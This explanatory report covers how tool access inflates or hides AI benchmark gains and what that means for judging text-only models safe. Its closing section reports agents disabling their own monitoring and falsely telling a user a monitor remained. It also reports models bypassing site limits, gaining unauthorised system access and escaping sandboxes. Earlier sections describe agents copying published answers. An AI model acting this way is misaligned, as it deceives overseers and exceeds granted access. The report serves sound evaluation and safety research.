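A model with tools often reads and writes more text than the same model without them, and more text can raise a score by itself. *OpenVLHarness* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on questions about images, using a scaffold with tools for zooming in, finding objects, estimating depth, searching the web and running Python. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Luna averaged 45.8% on 22 benchmarks without the scaffold and 56.5% with it. At maximum effort without tools, it averaged 48.0% and used more than three times as many tokens as the medium-effort run with tools. Measured against this maximum-effort run, the gain from tools falls from 10.7 points to 8.5, so extra computation could explain about a fifth of the original gain.

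Longer reasoning accounted for a larger share of the gain in a small test on code. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested a model on 15 hard programming tasks. The model solved 11 in a single reply, 13 when it reasoned for longer, and 14 in a scaffold where one step proposes a solution and another reviews it. Longer reasoning thus produced two of the three extra solutions, but the proportion is very uncertain with so few tasks.

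An evaluator can also inflate the gain by limiting the model's reasoning. In *MathConstraint* (2026), Python raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 18.5% to 70.5% on combinatorial problems, but the model had no budget for extended thinking. With one, the gain would probably have been smaller than 52 points. A tight limit on tool use shrinks the gain. Cutting the number of rounds in which models could use Python from eight to four lowered their scores by up to 37 points.

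Models sometimes write less reasoning when they have tools. In *ReVision* (2026), access to tools shortened a model's written reasoning by 60.5% to 89.8% per reasoning turn on six sets of image questions. If the lost reasoning was useful, the measured gain from tools understates what they could add. But shorter reasoning can also mean that the tool is handling steps the model would otherwise write out. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) reports that one Qwen3 model wrote 31% less reasoning with tools and lost 4.1 points in mathematics, while a version specialised in programming wrote 43% less and gained 10.5.

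Extra attempts are a simpler problem, because when one success is enough, they can only raise the score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran a coding agent based on the open model DeepSWE-preview ten times on SWE-bench Verified. It solved 34.4% of the tasks with one attempt and 52.9% with five. A tool that does nothing could therefore appear to add 18.5 points if five attempts with it were compared to one attempt without it. Yang and colleagues found a similar rise for SWE-agent, from 17.9% with one attempt to 32.7% with six.

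Scores can also depend on sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. In a second scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at 0, whereas another model, Devstral-2, scored about the same at both settings tested.

### Training for one way of working

Training a model to use a tool may make it worse without the tool, which inflates the measured gain from switching the tool on. This happened when Cheng and colleagues trained a small model only on examples that used Python.

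The same can happen when a model moves between scaffolds. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on recorded runs from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points in another, while the scores of models without that training varied far less. A text-only prompt may be just as unfamiliar to a model trained mostly with tools, which would inflate the measured gain from tools. If a model has never been trained with the tool, the measured gain is instead too small, because the model uses the tool poorly.

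*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) breaks down the gain by counting four groups of questions: failures that the model corrects after calling a tool, failures that it corrects when a tool is available but not called, and successes that it loses in each of these two ways. If training mostly changes the answers that involve no call, little of the gain comes from the tool itself. The counts still depend on the score without tools, so an evaluator also needs to test the model from before the training.

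### Answers the agent can look up

Many benchmarks take their tasks from public websites, where the solutions are also public. In Liu and Han's early runs on SWE-bench Verified, the agents had web access, and an audit found that DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts, or 71%. Of the attempts that fetched the fix, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. If the attempts that fetched the fix would otherwise have passed at the same rate as those that never used the network, the leak added about 18 points to the overall score. It added more if the agents mainly looked up fixes for the harder tasks.

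Claude models fetched the fix in only 4 of 445 attempts, so the leak would also have distorted the ranking. Liu and Han discarded all these results and blocked network access instead of relying on an instruction in the prompt.

Blocking web access may not stop an agent from looking up the answer. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Claw-SWE-Bench* that the test environments for projects in languages other than Python still contained each project's later history, including the fix. An agent could search that history for the change number mentioned in the task. After the researchers removed the later history, none of eight models scored higher. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. The researchers ran each condition only once, so the smallest of these losses could be chance, but chance doesn't easily explain why none of the eight scores rose.

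A text-only system can't look anything up, so leaks of this kind always inflate the measured gain from tools. They are especially hard to handle when web search is the tool being tested, because the system is supposed to find relevant pages but not the answer key.

### How the scaffold collects the answer

A scaffold can also fail to deliver a correct answer to the scoring software. Liu and Han's example of a badly connected scaffold comes from *Claw-SWE-Bench*, which now reports that GLM 5.1 averaged 19.3% over three runs with the minimal connection and 71.2% with the complete one.

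With the minimal connection, the model had to write its repair as a text patch with exact line numbers and context, and the scoring software could not apply 69.1% of these patches. With the complete connection, the model edited the files directly and the scaffold generated the patch from those edits. Fewer than 1.5% of these patches failed to apply. Among the patches that did apply, about 62% were correct with the minimal connection and 72% with the complete one. Formatting therefore explains most of the 52-point difference.

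A poor connection hides the gain if it affects the condition with tools. More often it affects the text-only condition and inflates the gain, because a model without tools has to write a patch by hand. Most of GPT-4 Turbo's patches failed to apply in the original retrieval-only test of SWE-bench, so some of its gain in SWE-agent probably came from no longer having to format patches. An evaluator could avoid this by letting the text-only system return whole functions and having the scaffold insert them.

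Even with complete connections, scaffolds can differ by more than they did in Liu and Han's tests. Zheng, Han and colleagues tested seven general-purpose scaffolds, and Qwen 3.6-flash scored between 38.5% and 62.8% depending on the scaffold. A gain from tools measured with one scaffold may not hold with another.

### How much do identical runs differ?

Scores vary even when the same test is repeated with nothing changed. Bjarnason and colleagues tested every combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperatures, running each of the 12 set-ups ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a set-up's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied at temperature zero, because rounding and the way the server groups requests can change which token comes next.

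A single different token can change the rest of a run. In two runs on the same task, a Qwen3 model wrote the same first 93 tokens and then phrased its next sentence differently. In one run it went on to search a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole folder and solved the task. Long tasks have more points where runs can diverge like this. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in web applications, one model earned 0.80 of the available credit on an expense claim in its first run and 0.10 in its third.

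If σ is the standard deviation of the score between runs and d is the true difference between two conditions, then

runs needed per condition ≈ 15.7 · (σ / d)².

The factor 15.7 gives a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The median σ in these tests was 1.5 points, so an evaluator needs two runs per condition to detect a difference of 5 points, nine for 2 points and 36 for 1 point. These run counts apply to the same 500 tasks, and more runs don't show how the gain would change on other tasks.

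The number of tasks sets a second limit. When two conditions share the same tasks, only the tasks with different outcomes help show which condition is better. Liu and Han found that two runs of the same model in different scaffolds had different outcomes on about 14% of tasks. If neither condition is better, each difference is equally likely to favor either one, like the toss of a fair coin. Five tosses all land the same way about 6% of the time, which is too often to count as significant, and six do so about 3% of the time.

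| | 45 tasks | 445 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected disagreements | about 6 | about 62 |
| Typical difference due to chance | 2.5 tasks, or 6 points | 8 tasks, or 2 points |
| Smallest difference that counts as significant | 6 tasks, or 13 points | about 16 tasks, or 3.5 points |
| Power | 13 points detected half the time | 5 points detected four times in five |

The difference that chance typically produces between the two conditions is the square root of the number of tasks on which they disagree. With 45 tasks, there are fewer than six disagreements about 38% of the time, and then no difference can reach significance. If there are exactly six, all of them must favour the same condition for the difference to be significant. With ten times as many tasks, the number of disagreements also grows tenfold, but the chance difference grows only about threefold.

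A large tool gain is easier to detect than the table suggests, because it changes far more than 14% of the outcomes. If a tool turns 20 of 45 tasks from failures into successes and two from successes into failures, the net gain of 18 tasks is nearly four times the typical chance difference. Gains of a few points are harder to distinguish from chance. In Liu and Han's first run on 445 tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second run, one scaffold scored 3.4 points lower than another, a statistically significant difference. Averaged over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

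### Comparing only the questions with a tool call

A model tends to call a tool on particular kinds of question, so the difference in scores between questions with and without calls reflects the kind of question as well as the tool's effect. In OpenVLHarness's tests, GPT-6 Luna scored 48.0% on the 780 questions where it called the coding tool and about 68% on the rest. That gap of about 20 points doesn't measure the tool's effect alone.

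A paired comparison corrects this by scoring the same 780 questions without any tools. Without them, Luna got only 37.1%, so the questions were hard and the scaffold had added 10.9 points. But the scaffold offers nine tools, and Luna could also use the other eight on these questions. Zhou, Yang and colleagues therefore calculated the same difference for the questions on which Luna did not call the coding tool, and found a gain of 9.5 points. The coding tool may have contributed very little of the 10.9-point gain.

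Image search passes this check more convincingly. Luna gained 26.7 points on the questions where it searched for images. The paper reports a gain of 2.8 points on the other questions, though its overall averages imply about 8. Both figures are far below 26.7. However, the questions that call for an image search may be ones where any help raises scores more. An evaluator would have to withhold only image search on a random half of the questions to find out.

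The gain should be zero on questions where a model called no tool. The measured gain on these questions ranged from −1.8 to 1.8 points across five models, so the prompt and the scoring contributed little to the overall gains of 6 to 10 points.

Another way to avoid the problem is to sort the questions in advance. *When Tools Get in the Way* pairs 500 questions that need a particular tool with 500 that don't, so the model's behaviour doesn't affect which group a question is in.

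### A study with a placebo tool

Bellam (2026), in *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?*, controlled for several of these confounds at once. Nine open models received bug reports from SWE-bench tasks outside the Verified set and had to name the functions that a repair would change. An answer was right if the first ten names covered all of them. The main conditions were:

| Condition | What the model could use |
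|---|---|
| No access | The bug report only |
| Text search | Searching for text, reading files and listing folders |
| Search by meaning | Text search, plus a tool that finds functions similar in meaning to a query |
| Code map | Text search, plus tools that look up functions and the links between them |
| All tools | Everything above |
| Placebo | The same tools, but the added ones show random functions from the same project |

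The placebo tools have the same names, descriptions and output format as the real ones. If they help as much as the real tools, the benefit comes from having more tools or a different prompt; otherwise, it comes from the information the real tools return.

Each model attempted 500 tasks five times in every condition except the one without access, which Bellam ran twice. Bellam fixed the hypotheses, tests and criteria before drawing the tasks, and registered them publicly after the main runs but before reading the results. That makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

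| Model | No access | Text search | All tools | Gain from added tools, in points | Effect of placebo, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 7.2% | 5.8 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.9% | 8.9% | 16.6% | 7.7 | −2.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.1% | 11.4% | 21.4% | 10.1 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.2% | 15.7% | 22.5% | 6.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.4% | 28.2% | 35.4% | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 28.9% | 31.4% | 2.6 | 0.4 |
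| Gemma 4 E2B | 3.1% | 14.6% | 22.6% | 8.1 | −4.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2.7% | 18.8% | 25.4% | 6.6 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.4% | 21.6% | 22.7% | 1.2 | −0.1 |

The last two columns compare each condition with text search. The placebo did not significantly help any model and misled two small ones, so the gain came from the information. Search by meaning accounted for most of the gain.

The gain was smaller for the largest model in each family than for the small ones, though the Gemma result is weak evidence because the 12B model failed to submit an answer in more than half of its runs. Basic access to the project, by contrast, mostly helped larger models more. Text search added 4.3 points for Qwen3-4B and 12.8 for Qwen3-32B. Whether tools help small or large models more therefore depends on which tools the baseline already includes.

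To learn why the added tools helped Qwen3-32B so little, Bellam counted how often each model's tools returned all the right functions. The added tools raised this share from 63% of runs with text search alone to 70% for the 32B model, and from 37% to 61% for the 4B model. In a follow-up experiment, putting the right functions in a list of search results before the model's first turn raised the 32B model's score by 21.4 points and the 4B model's by 16.4. The larger model made better use of a result but needed the extra tools less. When the baseline was a more restricted shell, the 32B model found less by itself, and the same tools added 10.2 points.

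On 1,250 tasks, the 4B model with all the tools scored 4.6 points below the 32B model with text search alone (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 6.3). Bellam had decided beforehand to accept a shortfall only if the data ruled out one of more than 5 points, which they did not. The result therefore does not support the hope that such tools will let a small model replace a large one. The shortfall also varied with the wording of the prompt. It was 7.4 points with the main version on 500 of the tasks, and 4.3 and 0.4 points with two paraphrases. None of these models had extra training with the tools, unlike TRICE-30B, which outscored larger text-only models in mathematics once it had Python.

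### Format, memory and room to improve

The study also checks three further confounds, the first of which is format. The 4B model gave at least one valid location in 44% of its runs with text search and 83% with all tools, partly because the added tools print locations in the required form and the model can copy them. This inflates the gain. But the placebo prints the same form without helping, and all nine models also gained when Bellam scored only whether they had named the right files.

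The second is contamination, the presence of test answers in a model's training data. It usually hides part of a tool gain, because the model remembers answers that it would otherwise need the tool to find. Without access to the project, Qwen3-32B named the right functions in 16.1% of the tasks, more than half its score with text search. That score could come from memory or from the bug reports, which often name the faulty function. Only tasks newer than the models could separate the two explanations, and on 300 of these, Qwen3-32B still scored 20.7% without access. Much of its score without access therefore comes from reading the reports. The 4B model still gained 11.4 points from the added tools on these newer tasks.

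The third is little room to improve. The 32B model already found most of the right code, which limited how much search tools could help. A ceiling effect similarly limits the gain on V*, a test of finding details in photographs, where OpenVLHarness raised GPT-6 Astra from 93.7% to 97.4%.

### A protocol for measuring a tool gain

These cases suggest the following procedure:

1. Before running anything, choose the tasks, the scoring rule and the smallest gain that would matter. Include tasks newer than the model.
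2. Block the network, delete later versions of the test files, and search the run records for copied solutions. If web search is the tool under test, use questions whose answers nobody has published.
3. Collect answers in the same way in both conditions. Pass some known correct solutions through the scaffold first, and report how many answers it could not read.
4. Allow the same number of attempts and use the same sampling settings. Raise both token budgets until the scores stop rising.
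5. Run the model without the tool, with the tool and with a placebo. If its developer trained it to use the tool, also test the version from before that training.
6. Repeat every condition several times, with several wordings of the prompt. Use at least two scaffolds, as Zhang and colleagues propose, if the result is supposed to hold beyond one.
7. Compare all the tasks in pairs, whether or not the model called the tool. Report the starting score, the repaired and spoiled answers, the share of tasks with a call, and the runs that reached a limit.

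The placebo only helps explain the tool gain, and subtracting its score instead of the score without the tool can exaggerate the benefit. For Gemma 4 E2B, the real tools beat the placebo by 12.5 points but beat text search by only 8.1, because random results lowered the placebo score. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* also recommends a condition in which the model receives the tool's report without having to request it. A model that does well with the report but badly with the tool has trouble obtaining the information.

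The full procedure is expensive. With 500 tasks and five runs, the three basic conditions require 7,500 attempts for each combination of model, prompt and scaffold. Computer control costs much more per attempt. Yuan and colleagues reported a cost of $72.40 per task for Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0. At that rate, five runs of the benchmark's 108 tasks would cost about $39,000, not counting any placebo runs.

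An evaluator who can't do all of this should keep the checks for leaks, lost answers and unequal budgets, and do fewer repeated runs. A single run of a few hundred tasks is enough to distinguish a 30-point gain from noise. But if the agent has been copying published fixes, ten more runs will still give an inflated score.

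## What do the gains imply for judging a text-only system safe?

Testing a model with tools is slow and expensive, while a text-only test needs little more than questions and a way to mark the replies. A developer might therefore rely on the text-only test to decide whether to release a model. Suppose it picks tasks that only a dangerous model could do well, such as writing exploits, and decides that a score of 50% would be too high. The model scores 30% without tools, and the developer concludes that it is safe to release.

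That conclusion combines two claims. The competence claim is that the model can't do the dangerous tasks well enough to matter. The access claim is that the released system has no means of acting, because it can only send text to a person. Suppose the bookshop uses a model to answer customers' questions. If the model could write a program that empties other people's gift cards but has nowhere to run it, it has competence without access. If the owner connects it to the shop's payment account and it refunds the wrong orders, it has access without much competence, and the shop can lose money in either case.

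A tool gain is evidence about the competence claim, because it measures how much better the model does the tasks when something runs its code. It doesn't show whether the released system has an interpreter, because the developer decides that. Scores on some benchmarks depend on both competence and access. A low text-only score on OSWorld, for example, is evidence that the model lacks access, not that it lacks competence.

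### Users can add what the developer left out

A text-only system can still write code, and its users can run that code themselves. Someone who copies a program from a chat window, runs it and pastes the error message back is doing by hand what a scaffold does automatically. This takes seconds for one calculation, but it would be tedious for a long job. On ExploitBench, for example, Claude Mythos Preview typically needed 110 to 200 turns to reach the top level.

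Anyone who can send requests to the model from a program can automate the copying. Many scaffolds are open source, and a minimal one is often enough. The protection a developer gets from leaving out tools therefore depends on how it releases the model. If the model is available only in a chat window, the developer can limit how fast people use it. If other programs can use the model, the developer can still close an account. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can do neither.

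Davidson and colleagues similarly concluded from their survey of cheap improvements that regulators who watch only the companies with the most computing power will miss some of the abilities that other people add. They recommend a "safety buffer", which means restricting an ability that is not yet dangerous if later improvements are likely to make it so.

Eli and Joel, who extended this survey for SaferAI, a risk assessment organisation, apply the argument to weights that leave the developer's control through open release, theft or a leak. The weights stay the same, but the systems people build on them improve, so an assessment made on release day also has to cover later systems. They tried to estimate how fast such improvements arrive but judged the existing data insufficient. They want experiments that test how well several improvements combine and that measure gains on benchmarks of dangerous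 abilities rather than average gains across ordinary tasks.

The developer also can't predict the gain from the text-only score. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo scored almost the same on the buffer-overflow tests with the original prompt, but only GPT-4 Turbo improved much with Project Naptime. Part of its gain may have come from having room to reason, but a user can also give the model that room.

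### When a text-only score is good evidence

If tools add almost nothing in some field, the competence claim can rely on a model's text-only score. This is most likely where the model can't test its work. For instance, running a program can't show whether a letter will persuade its reader. AISI found that extra computation helps most when an agent can check what it has done, and that on HealthBench, the set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget.

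HealthBench is only indirect evidence about tools, because the models had no tools at any budget. A code interpreter might add nothing to medical advice while web search adds a lot. Before relying on a text-only score, an evaluator needs at least one test in the same field, with and without the tool, for each kind of tool that users are likely to add.

The on/off test also needs a text-only system as its baseline. Banning code execution barely affected how well two commercial agents repaired software, but they could still open and edit every file. A developer who used that result to justify a text-only test would overlook the gain from file access, which was probably larger than the gain from code execution.

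The access claim has a better defence. If nothing executes the model's output, the model can't place an order itself, because a person has to carry out every step and can refuse. This protects against accidents however competent the model is. It does little against a user who wants to cause harm, since that user carries out the steps.

It also works only if people notice what is wrong with the code they run. A shop owner who ran the program that identified American vendors by their names would have made the same mistake as the agent that wrote it.

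A text-only test can still show that a model exceeds a safety threshold. If the threshold is 50% and the model scores 60% without tools, the developer can stop testing, because a user can always leave the tools off. But a score of 30% is only a lower bound on what the model can do for someone who adds tools.

### A threshold of 50% and a score of 30%

Let T be the danger threshold, s the text-only score and g the tool gain, all in percentage points. The verdict "below the threshold" survives the addition of tools if

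s + g < T, or g < T − s.

Here T − s is 50 − 30 = 20 points, so the verdict holds for a gain of 1 point and fails for a gain of 30:

| Tool gain | Score with tools | Below 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 31% | Yes |
| 30 points | 60% | No |

Both sizes are realistic, since GPT-5.5 gained about 1 point from web search when describing people and places, and six models gained 31 points from running their code on algorithmic problems. Without knowing which case is closer to the dangerous tasks, the developer can't tell whether a 20-point margin is more than enough or far too small.

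The model fails 70 tasks out of 100 and needs 20 more successes to reach the threshold. If it still passes every task it passes now when given the tool, fixing 29% of the failures is enough. The developer could count how many failed answers came from a calculation slip or an untested guess, which running the code might have fixed. This takes little effort and could show that the margin is too small, but it can't establish that the margin is large enough, because an agent may also find methods that the text-only model never tried.

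A developer might try to avoid a new test by borrowing the gain from an older model. Suppose a tool raised the older model's score on the same tasks from 60% to 80%. The prediction for the new model depends on which unit the developer carries over:

| What stays the same | Predicted score with tools |
|---|---|
| Ratio of the scores (1.33) | 40% |
| Gain in points (20) | 50% |
| Factor by which the odds rise (2.67) | 53% |
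| Share of errors removed (half) | 65% |

The predictions fall on both sides of the threshold, and the older result doesn't show which unit is right for the new model. The older model may also have been worse at using tools. A developer who took the margin for the buffer-overflow tests from GPT-3.5 Turbo would have allowed for a gain of 2 points in GPT-4 Turbo, which gained 80. The margin therefore has to come from tests of current models in the relevant field.

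The estimated score with tools needs to be far enough below the threshold to allow for chance errors. If a text-only system scores 30% on a test of 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval is about 9 points either way. Suppose a closely related model gained 12 points from tools, give or take 7. The best estimate of the system's score with tools is then 42%, which is below a threshold of 50%. But if the two errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is √(9² + 7²), or about 11 points, so the score could be as high as 53%. The developer therefore can't be confident that the score is below the threshold.

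The threshold also has to refer to the same set-up as the score. If experts chose 50% because an agent at that level would be dangerous, and tools add 30 points, the equivalent threshold for a text-only test is 20%, which the model with 30% would exceed.

Once the evaluator has tested the current model with good tools on the right tasks, the resulting score is more direct evidence than a text-only score plus a margin. The evaluator still needs a margin for things no test can include yet, such as better scaffolds and future models.

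### A margin that an evaluator used

METR used such a margin when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It asked whether models OpenAI might develop over the next six months could speed up AI research more than tenfold, or could obtain the resources they need to run independently and resist shutdown. METR tested the model as an agent, so the margin didn't have to make up for missing tools.

The model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR projected this forward using the past growth of OpenAI's models. Its cautious estimate for April 2026, which only 2.5% of its simulated projections exceeded, was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR judged that even 20 hours would be below the level needed for either danger. The cautious estimate is about 5 times the measured time horizon,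 and 20 hours is 7.4 times.

METR then looked for ways it could have underestimated the model. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. Two other scaffolds, including OpenAI's Codex, seemed to do worse than METR's, though not on exactly the same tasks. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the time horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting runs in which the model cheated raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. None of these changes came close to using up the margin.

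A small token budget might have led METR to underestimate what the models can do. On AISI's security tasks, a larger budget raised the leading models' time horizon about sevenfold, nearly as much as METR's whole margin. AISI used different tasks and a stricter success rate, so its figures don't apply directly to METR's results, but they show why METR had to check the budget before trusting the margin.

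The assessment also relied on OpenAI's assurance, which METR didn't verify, that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published text. METR warns that a breakthrough in algorithms or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend. But it has also found that agents usually do worse in messy real situations than on benchmarks, which makes the estimate more cautious.

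### What developers and regulators ask for

The published rules mostly concern what a model makes possible, which is hard to establish from a text-only test. They largely let the developer choose the tests.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. One of its thresholds is a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that a developer whose model reaches this threshold make a strong argument that neither use of its products nor theft of the weights will make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. A text-only score might support the argument about a text-only product, but it would be poor support for the argument about theft, because a thief can add tools.

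Another threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to act autonomously and deceptively. Because this threshold depends partly on access, the same model could cross it inside an AI company and stay below it in the bookshop's chat window. For research automation, where the stakes are higher, Anthropic recommends that developers also consider internal tools that have fewer restrictions than their products.

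Anthropic says that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It asks for a convincing argument instead, and acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It presents these recommendations as goals for the whole industry and doesn't promise to follow them unilaterally. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but it didn't quantify this safety margin.

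GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how such company frameworks became a foundation for laws, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. For the AI Act, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, gives the details on testing. The European Commission says the code's chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The code is optional, and the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company may show in other ways that it complies with the law. The Commission was due to begin enforcement on 2 August 2026.

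Two definitions in the *Code of Practice for GPAI* are reasons not to judge a model safe from text-only tests alone. A "model" can have many versions, including "versions with access to different tools", and an assessment generally has to cover all the versions that together create the risk. These include the most advanced versions, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use, so a company that sells both a chat assistant and an agent with a shell can't assess only the assistant.

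The code also defines elicitation as work to improve a model's abilities systematically, so that a test can measure the full range "that can likely be attained". "Use" of a model includes use by people other than its developer. Together, these definitions seem to cover tools that a user would probably add, even if the company never offers them. How much effort is enough is a matter of judgement, because the code sets no numerical threshold for "likely".

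The code calls for evidence that results hold outside the test, for example by documenting how the test differs from real use. If customers will use a model with an interpreter, a text-only test differs from real use in a way that matters. The code's examples of sound measurement include large samples, repeated runs under varied conditions, controls for confounds and detailed inspection of what the model did. These are also the main requirements for measuring the gain from a tool.

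Evaluators' own guidance, such as the International Network's warning against too little elicitation, is more specific about effort. AISI treats a score that is still rising when the budget runs out as a lower bound, and now tests leading models at several budgets. It is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by finding the point at which more computation no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. A similar rule would suit tools. An evaluator could keep adding likely tools until the score stopped rising, and describe any earlier result as a lower bound.

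### Harm that depends on access

Even if a developer does all this and the model with tools scores well below the danger threshold, an agent built on the model can still do damage. This is because a competence test measures which tasks the agent can finish, and usually doesn't measure what else it changes while doing them.

OpenAI disclosed two such cases in October 2026, both involving agents doing programming work inside the company (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One agent had been told not to send messages during an earlier search, and took this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team. The other removed a monitor from a program to make it match a reference version, then told the user that it hadn't. Both had considered whether to keep the safeguards.

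The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also found several cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off. The company doesn't yet know whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tend to evade monitoring, and it is developing tests for that tendency.

A benchmark could have counted the job with the missing monitor as a success. Many scoring scripts compare the finished work with a reference, and the agent removed the monitor to match one. If tools let a model finish more such jobs, the measured gain rises whether or not the model leaves the monitors in place. A text-only system might have suggested the same code, and a programmer might have overlooked the missing lines, but the system couldn't have switched off the alerts itself.

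Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unwanted action by Claude. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that protected some data, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

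Submitting a form takes very little skill, so a model far below any threshold for dangerous competence could do the same. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. This removed the means of submitting forms on live sites without reducing the model's competence, which is how withholding execution is supposed to work.

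Withholding access protects people only if the model really lacks it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, where the same behaviour would have harmed nobody, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

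Anthropic found three of the four cases by searching about 141,000 records of runs that might have had internet access. The search missed some other runs that also had access, including the fourth case. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as severe. The cases show that a developer can believe for months that it has withheld access when it hasn't. We can't infer from them how often released products would behave as these models did, because the tests were hacking exercises and the models ran without the security safeguards of the released versions.

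Isolation can also fail without a configuration error. The Korea Times reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Unlike a system that only returns text, an agent that can run code inside a sandbox could use that code to break out. This is a reason to distinguish "no execution" from "execution in a sandbox" when a developer describes a product as safe.

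The *Code of Practice for GPAI* relies partly on reports after the event to address harm that testing misses. A company that follows the code must send the authorities a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The limit is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The company must also report patterns in its monitoring data that may be connected to the incident, including near misses.
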